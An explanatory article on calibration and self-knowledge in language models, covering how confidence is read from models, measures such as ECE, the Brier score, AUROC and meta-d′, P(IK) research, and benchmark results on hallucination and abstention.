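# Calibration and Self-Knowledge in AI Models: What It Would Mean for a Model to Know the Limits of Its Knowledge

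## What would it mean for a model to know the limits of its knowledge?

A language model is a program that learns from text and produces text, including answers to questions. Researchers who study calibration examine whether a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Those who study self-knowledge also examine whether the model has information about its own abilities beyond what anyone could guess by reading the question.

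In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of lead author Adam Tauman Kalai, telling it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The paper also imagines two models with the same knowledge. Model A outputs "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, while Model B guesses and so would mislead someone who asked for a birthday that neither model knew.

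Two real models come close to this pair. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

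### How a model comes to have facts

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Nobody labels the statements in the text as true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow. But a model can't infer a person's birthday from the rest of the text, so it has to either remember the date or guess. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

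Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies, which turns it into something like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward replies more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 for an answer that a checker confirms and 0 for anything else. Developers use RLVR heavily for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

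The finished model still produces probabilities, and the software around it usually draws each token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 1 the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A model asked three times for someone's birthday can therefore give three different dates, and if only one is right, it is not obvious what it means to say that the model knows the birthday. Philosophers have proposed definitions of knowledge, and in *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which they prefer and whether language models can know anything. Experimenters mostly settle for a definition they can compute.

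One such definition counts right answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question eight times and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable replies were right. To know a fact, the model had to pass four questions, two phrasings in each direction. For example, it had to name both the club where Oasis played its first gig and the band whose first gig was there. They also tested whether the model "encodes" the fact, meaning that it can supply the missing piece when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts. Without a chain of thought, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33% of them.

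In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge by how reliably right answers rank above wrong ones. They collect many answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and measure how often the right one scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Across three open models, measured knowledge was 40% higher, in relative terms, with the probe than with the best output-based score. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

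Where a model's knowledge ends depends on how the boundary is defined. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an outward boundary, around what a model answers correctly on every phrasing tested, from a wider parametric boundary, around what it would answer correctly on at least one phrasing. Users encounter the outward boundary, so "knowledge boundary" here means the line between questions a model can answer reliably and those it cannot.

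### Confidence, and four ways to read it

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for how likely the model's answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of whether the numbers match those frequencies. A model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to decide which answers to trust.

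Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". A model can abstain too rarely or too often. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, examined a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had supporting documents to consult. Many of its wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. They also sampled more replies to the questions on which it had abstained. For some of these, nearly all the replies that attempted an answer were right.

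None of this tells an experimenter where to find the number. There are four usual places.

**Token probabilities.** Every answer has a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which researchers usually rescale so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. Reading it takes almost no extra computation but requires access to numbers that some companies' interfaces hide. The probability applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses, so a model that divides its probability between "NYC" and "New York City" looks unsure of both. It also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this across five models and four sets of questions by holding each answer fixed and changing only what preceded it. The average score was 0.15 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.73 when they followed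 the prompt that had originally produced them. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. For confidence that the same models stated in digits, that chance was 0.70, so token probabilities did worse than stated confidence with the bare question and better with the original prompt.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and see how many of the answers agree in meaning. This needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared agreement with verbalized confidence and probes on five small Qwen2.5 models, and agreement was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, it can't detect errors that the model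 makes consistently, such as a popular misconception that it repeats in all ten answers.

**Verbalized confidence** is confidence that the model states as part of its output. It takes a few extra tokens, works through any interface and is the only kind that an ordinary user sees. But it depends heavily on the format requested. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between the formats ran from only −0.07 to 0.25, when they should have agreed closely. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies stated 90 or more. Under the scoring rule, a model with probability *p* of being right would average 3*p* − 2 points by answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above two thirds. Yet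 the model passed on 27% of the questions where it had stated at least 90.

Numbers may be an awkward way for a model to express its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats verbal hedges as a signal separate from stated percentages because the human text in pretraining expresses doubt mostly through hedges. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that the probabilities of the answer's tokens explain only about 5% of the variance in the stated number, so that number is not a readout of the token probabilities.

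Training a probe requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with graded answers, after which each reading takes almost no extra compute. The results of Gekhman and colleagues show that a probe can find information the output doesn't reveal. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes began to work very early in the network, but in 9 of 11 cases a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probes at that depth. The early signal may therefore have been little more than a record of which topics give the model trouble. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

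### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this field goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2022. They worked mainly with base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first tested the models on multiple-choice questions and found that the largest ones gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell.

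For open questions, which have no options to choose from, the researchers first had the model produce an answer. They then showed it the question and that answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True). P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but calibration became reasonable with twenty. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, at least when answers were short. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

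P(True) is still a judgment about the world, since whether George Washington was the first president does not depend on which model proposed his name. Kadavath and colleagues wanted a quantity that concerned the model, so they defined P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained a model to predict the probability that it could answer a question correctly. The model first answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, and the answers were graded. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The whole model, with a small extra output added, was then fine-tuned to predict the label from the question alone. Having the model state the probability in words showed no great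 benefit in early trials. The paper acknowledges that the share of right answers is an imperfect measure of knowledge, and gives an example from the researcher Owain Evans: a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

On trivia questions of the kind it had trained on, the 52-billion-parameter model did well. Its P(IK) was well calibrated, and it ranked a question the model could answer above one it could not 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Smaller models had larger calibration errors. The harder test was to train on trivia alone and then change the task:

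| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The figures give the probability that P(IK) ranks an answerable question above an unanswerable one. Some of this ability carried over from trivia to every other task, and more of it carried over in larger models. But on story completion and math word problems the ranking was not far above chance. The P(IK) values were also mostly too low, and on story completion nearly all of them were low. Training on a broader set of tasks helped even with the math word problems, which were in neither training set, although the model went from underconfident to overconfident on them.

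P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

Kadavath and colleagues raised the main objection themselves, that the model might have learned only how hard a question is in general and not what it knows itself. They tested this on two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model gave a higher average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, than the other did on the questions that only it could answer. On the questions that only model A could answer, A averaged 0.46 and B 0.41. On those that only B could answer, B averaged 0.48 and A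 0.41.

They then trained each model on the other's record of successes and failures. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, it should learn to predict its own results better than the other model could. B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 against 0.846, on the same scale as the table), but the two models predicted A's results equally well (0.863). This is weak evidence for self-knowledge, because most of what P(IK) had captured was difficulty that the two models shared.

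### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a model "knows what it doesn't know" can mean that its confidence matches its accuracy. A model can meet this standard regardless of how it arrives at its confidence. Developers could check this routinely, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

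Knowing the limits of its knowledge can also mean that a model acts on its confidence, answering when confidence is high and abstaining when it is low. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still answer every question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence drives abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its token probabilities, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. The model abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or wording. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to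 69%.

To get causal evidence, they added a "confidence" direction to the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Abstention ranged from 67% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence. However, they had built that direction from cases that differed in how strongly the model favored its best answer over the abstain option, so we would expect it to have some effect on abstention.

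On the most ambitious reading, a model knows the limits of its knowledge only if its confidence comes from knowledge about itself. Suppose a model has learned that people rarely get obscure birthdays right, so it has low confidence in all its answers about them. Its confidence levels may be accurate and it may abstain when it should, but it is relying on a fact about birthdays that any observer could use just as well. Self-knowledge would require information about the model's own state. Kadavath and colleagues looked for such information and found only traces of it.

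People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, so the discussion below covers each one separately, starting with how to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

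## How is calibration measured, and how does it differ from capability?

Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer, $q_i$, and a grade for that answer, $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy is the average of the grades. The usual measures compare confidence with grades in different ways, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

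Three imaginary models, unrelated to the pair in Kalai's thought experiment, show how this happens. Each answers the same 100 questions.

- Model A gets 90 right and gives every answer confidence 0.9.
- Model B gets 50 right. It gives 50 of its answers confidence 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 confidence 0.1, and 5 of those are right.
- Model C gets 90 right and gives every answer confidence 1.0.

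### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ they take the difference between average confidence and accuracy, then average these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

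All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall in two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in both, so its ECE is also 0. C has an ECE of 0.1.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and grade:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

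Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every answer confidence 0.5 would score 0.25. At confidence 0.9, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so A scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Each half of B's answers averages 0.09, so B also scores 0.09. C scores 0.10 because each of its ten wrong answers contributes 1.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. Suppose that probability is $p$ and the model states $q$. Its expected score is

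$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is smallest only when $q = p$, which is why *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as strictly proper. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and grade, without squaring, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and a better one, 0.30, for claiming certainty. Developers who train models to state their confidence therefore often base the reward on a proper rule.

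ECE is not a proper scoring rule. If B gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE would still be 0, even though its confidence would no longer distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.09 to 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that any model can push its ECE toward zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

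AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(q^{+} > q^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q^{+} = q^{-})$$

Here $q^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $q^{-}$ the confidence in the wrong one. For A and C every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5, the same as chance. B has 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, which make 2,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,025 of them, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 25, and 450 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90.

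A is more capable than B, but only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to doubt. Discarding B's 50 low-confidence answers raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 90%, up from 50% overall. No cutoff on A's confidence would improve its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Their objection is fair for a user who has to weigh a probability against the consequences of an error. But someone with time to check ten answers out of a hundred needs a ranking, which A's perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't provide.

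### Why A and B have the same Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Put all answers with the same confidence $q_k$ into a group $k$, with $n_k$ answers and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the model's overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

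Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
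| Model B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Model C | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A has a low Brier score because it is usually right. B is right much less often, but makes up the difference by giving higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. So when two models differ in accuracy, their Brier scores alone can't show which one assesses itself better. Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing each forecaster with one who always states the overall average. The resulting score is 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty), which gives A 0, B 0.64 and C −0.11.

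### Where the measures mislead

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. A model might give 50 answers a confidence of 0.6 and get 40 of them right, then give another 50 a confidence of 0.8 and get 30 right. It is less accurate when it is more confident. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall in different bins and ECE is 0.2. With two bins, split at 0.5, all 100 answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is 0.

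Bins with few answers cause the opposite problem, making a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives four answers confidence 0.5, their accuracy will often be 25% or 75% by luck, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.19. With 100 answers in the bin, the average gap is about 0.04. Two ECE values are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same bins and similar numbers of questions.

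ECE can also improve without any change in the model's self-assessment. Suppose an earlier version of Model C also gave confidence 1.0 on every question but got only 60 right. Its ECE was 0.4, and further training lowered it to 0.1 purely by raising accuracy. ECE can worsen in the same way. If Model A takes a harder exam and gets half the questions right while still giving confidence 0.9, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

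A high AUROC can come from the mix of questions. B's 100 questions might consist of 50 about capital cities and 50 about obscure birthdays, with the same high confidence on every capital and the same low confidence on every birthday. Within either topic its AUROC would be 0.5, so you could not use its confidence to tell which birthday answers were wrong.

All these measures assume that each answer has a clear grade and that the confidence refers to that answer. For essays and other long outputs, researchers have not agreed on how to define the grade or the confidence. Even with short factual questions, a model that abstains gives no answer for the confidence to refer to.

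Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) encountered this problem in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, which tested 14 models on 3,000 questions. The questions were about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant passage blacked out. After each reply, they asked the model for its confidence in a separate prompt, with instructions to report 0 if it had given no factual answer. The share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across the models, with a median of 35.6%. When the models didn't report 0, eleven mostly gave 1, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 to 0.98.

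Those high values most likely reflect the model's confidence in its decision to abstain. A researcher who counted each abstention as a wrong answer with confidence 0.95 would mistake sensible caution for extreme overconfidence. Şenol and colleagues therefore computed ECE only on answers that the model gave without hedging. This is the right fix, but each model's ECE then covers a different set of questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave unhedged answers to about 14% of the questions and GPT-4o mini to about 73%. Half the questions also had no answer that the graders could count as right, so any confidence in an answer to them raised the error.

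### Separating self-assessment from skill at the task

Psychologists studying people's confidence met a related problem. In a typical experiment, someone sees a faint pattern, decides which of two kinds it is and then rates their confidence. A person with sharper eyesight gets more trials right and usually also has a higher AUROC, because clearer evidence makes it easier both to choose and to know that the choice was right. AUROC therefore partly reflects eyesight. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced the measure meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") to correct for this.

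It builds on signal detection theory, which treats the evidence on each trial as a single number drawn from one of two bell curves, one for each kind of pattern. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. It measures skill at the task, and researchers estimate it from two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of first-kind patterns the person identifies correctly, $F$ is the share of second-kind patterns they mistake for the first kind, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, d′ is about 2.

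The theory also predicts how well confidence should separate right choices from wrong ones at a given d′, because an ideal observer would be more confident the further the evidence lay from the dividing line. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person actually gave. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, and the person's confidence ratings leave out much of the available information. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence ratings draw on something the choice did not, such as a second thought after answering.

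The same calculation works for a language model that judges whether statements are true or false. Accepting a true statement counts toward $H$, accepting a false one counts toward $F$, and the model's stated confidence serves as the rating. A researcher could then compare a small model with a large one without counting the large model's better knowledge as better self-assessment. The ratio is most informative for verbalized confidence. If the researcher uses the probability of the chosen token, the choice and the confidence come from the same number, so a ratio near 1 would be unsurprising.

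This method has limits, however. The bell curves were a reasonable assumption about noise in perception, but they may not fit factual knowledge. The method also needs a spread of confidence levels, which the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested mostly lacked. It does not carry over directly to open questions. On a two-option test, confidence of 0.1 in one option means 0.9 in the other, so Model B should switch its answer. Its 50% accuracy would also give it a d′ of about 0, so the ratio would have no usable value. Meta-d′ depends on the order of the confidence levels and not on their values, so it can't replace ECE or the Brier score as a test of calibration.

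### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't record confidence. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because an answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0.

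Model B would score 50 on such a test if it answered every question, but only 45 if it withheld its 50 low-confidence answers. On a four-option test, even a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but even there an "I don't know" may score below a passable reply with invented details. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds that four older benchmarks that long dominated the leaderboards also give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the grading can affect which behaviors they keep.

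The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is more than 0 when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So answering pays only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for $t$ = 0.5, 3 points for $t$ = 0.75 and 9 points for $t$ = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle value as 2.) Some human exams have used penalties too, among them India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

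At $t$ = 0.75, Model A answers everything, because its confidence is always 0.9, and scores 90 − 3 × 10 = 60. B answers the 50 questions where its confidence is 0.9 and abstains on the rest, scoring 45 − 3 × 5 = 30. If it had answered every question, it would have scored 50 − 3 × 50 = −100. Good self-assessment therefore raises B's score by 130 points, but A still scores higher because it can answer more questions correctly. C also scores 60, since its overconfidence changes none of its decisions at this threshold. At $t$ = 0.95, where a wrong answer loses 19 points, A and B abstain throughout and score 0, while C answers everything and scores 90 − 190 = −100.

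The case for stating the threshold in the question is that developers will never agree on one penalty for wrong answers that suits every use. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model looks good when it is high and bad when it is low. When the question states the threshold, the best policy is always to answer if the chance of being right exceeds it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. When instructed always to guess, it picked the better of the two answers. Each cell below gives the score without the safeguard, then the score with it.

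| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, instructions say to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adding the safeguard would lower a model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, but with the rules stated, every model's score rose. An unstated rule can also distort a comparison. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% once the instructions told it to guess, so part of its apparent lack of knowledge had been caution.

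All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than if it had declined every question. This is strong evidence of overconfidence, since the prompt stated the penalty for an error. How well the test predicts everyday behavior is less clear because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold.

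A penalized score still mixes capability with self-assessment, as the gap between A's 60 points and B's 30 shows. Ravikumar wants benchmarks to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, along with ECE and the Brier score. Leaderboards would need more columns, but readers could see why one model is ahead of another.

### Are more capable models better calibrated?

Greater capability does not reliably bring good calibration. The clearest public figures on stated confidence come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Models answer each question and state their confidence. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the least accurate of the 55 entries gets 2.7%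 right with a calibration error of 89 percentage points, and the most accurate gets 54.8% right with an error of 39.

This looks like a large improvement in calibration, but much of it could be the effect of accuracy on calibration error. If an overconfident model gave every answer the same confidence, its error would be roughly that confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the two published figures therefore gives the constant confidence that would produce the same result. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these models as of February 2026:

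| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The last column shows no clear trend. Its figures are only rough equivalents, because real models vary their confidence from one question to the next, but they are consistent with models becoming more accurate while staying about as confident. The same sum gives 92% for the least accurate entry on the whole leaderboard and 94% for the most accurate.

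Some models break the pattern. Two entries on the Scale Labs leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Another gets only 20.3% right but has an error of 34, lower than the top model's. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee et al., April 2025) reported that those two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. So calibration can improve a great deal, but a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its calibration has improved.

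The way the organizers chose the questions also exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models of the time got them wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look badly overconfident on questions selected this way. If we kept only the ten questions that Model A got wrong, its confidence would be 0.9 and its accuracy zero. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used in the selection, and that alone could lower their calibration errors. Mistakes in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because a model that is rightly confident in a correct answer gets marked wrong. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

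A second benchmark, AA-Omniscience, measures whether models abstain but doesn't collect confidence estimates. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on net score, with 67, and on accuracy, with 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%.

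The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, while one that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%. If A and B took this test and answered whenever their confidence was above 0.5, A's rate would be 100% and B's about 9%, though A's net score would be 80 and B's 40. A low rate shows that a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, but not how many correct answers it also withholds.

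Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models did well then because they hallucinated less, and OpenAI's and xAI's because they knew more. On a later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score (33), GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy (57%), and Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate (17%). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's score of 67 understates the progress since then.

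Much of that progress came from greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the lead that Claude Fable 5 took in June mainly to higher accuracy. Among open-weight models, accuracy rises strongly with size. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, was more accurate still, at 67.2% against 65.4%. But of the questions it did not get right, it had attempted 72.6%, against 63.6% for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These changes offset each other, so the two models' net scores were level.

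Developers' reports include little about calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but the more recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked did not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues consider better than plain accuracy but not suited to every use.

How often a model holds back can also be a poor guide to its calibration. In the tests Şenol and colleagues ran in August 2026 with reasoning switched off, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged most often, on 86% of the questions, yet its unhedged answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42. Claude 5 Sonnet held back less, on 74%, and had the lowest ECE, 0.14. GPT-5.4-mini held back on only 28% but had the second-lowest ECE, 0.37. Across the 14 models, the tests detected no link between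 how often a model held back and how well calibrated it was, but with so few models they could have missed a moderate one.

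## Why are base models calibrated, and what does fine-tuning change?

The models on these leaderboards are finished assistants. Base models, which have only been pretrained, are usually much better calibrated, although developers do not train them to estimate their own accuracy. Their calibration is a side effect of how pretraining scores predictions.

### Log loss and next-word probabilities

In pretraining, the model's loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Training lowers the average loss.

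Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a word has probability $p$ of coming next and the model gives it probability $q$. If we lump all other words together, the expected loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to words that come next only 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering that probability to 0.6 would bring the loss down to 0.673.

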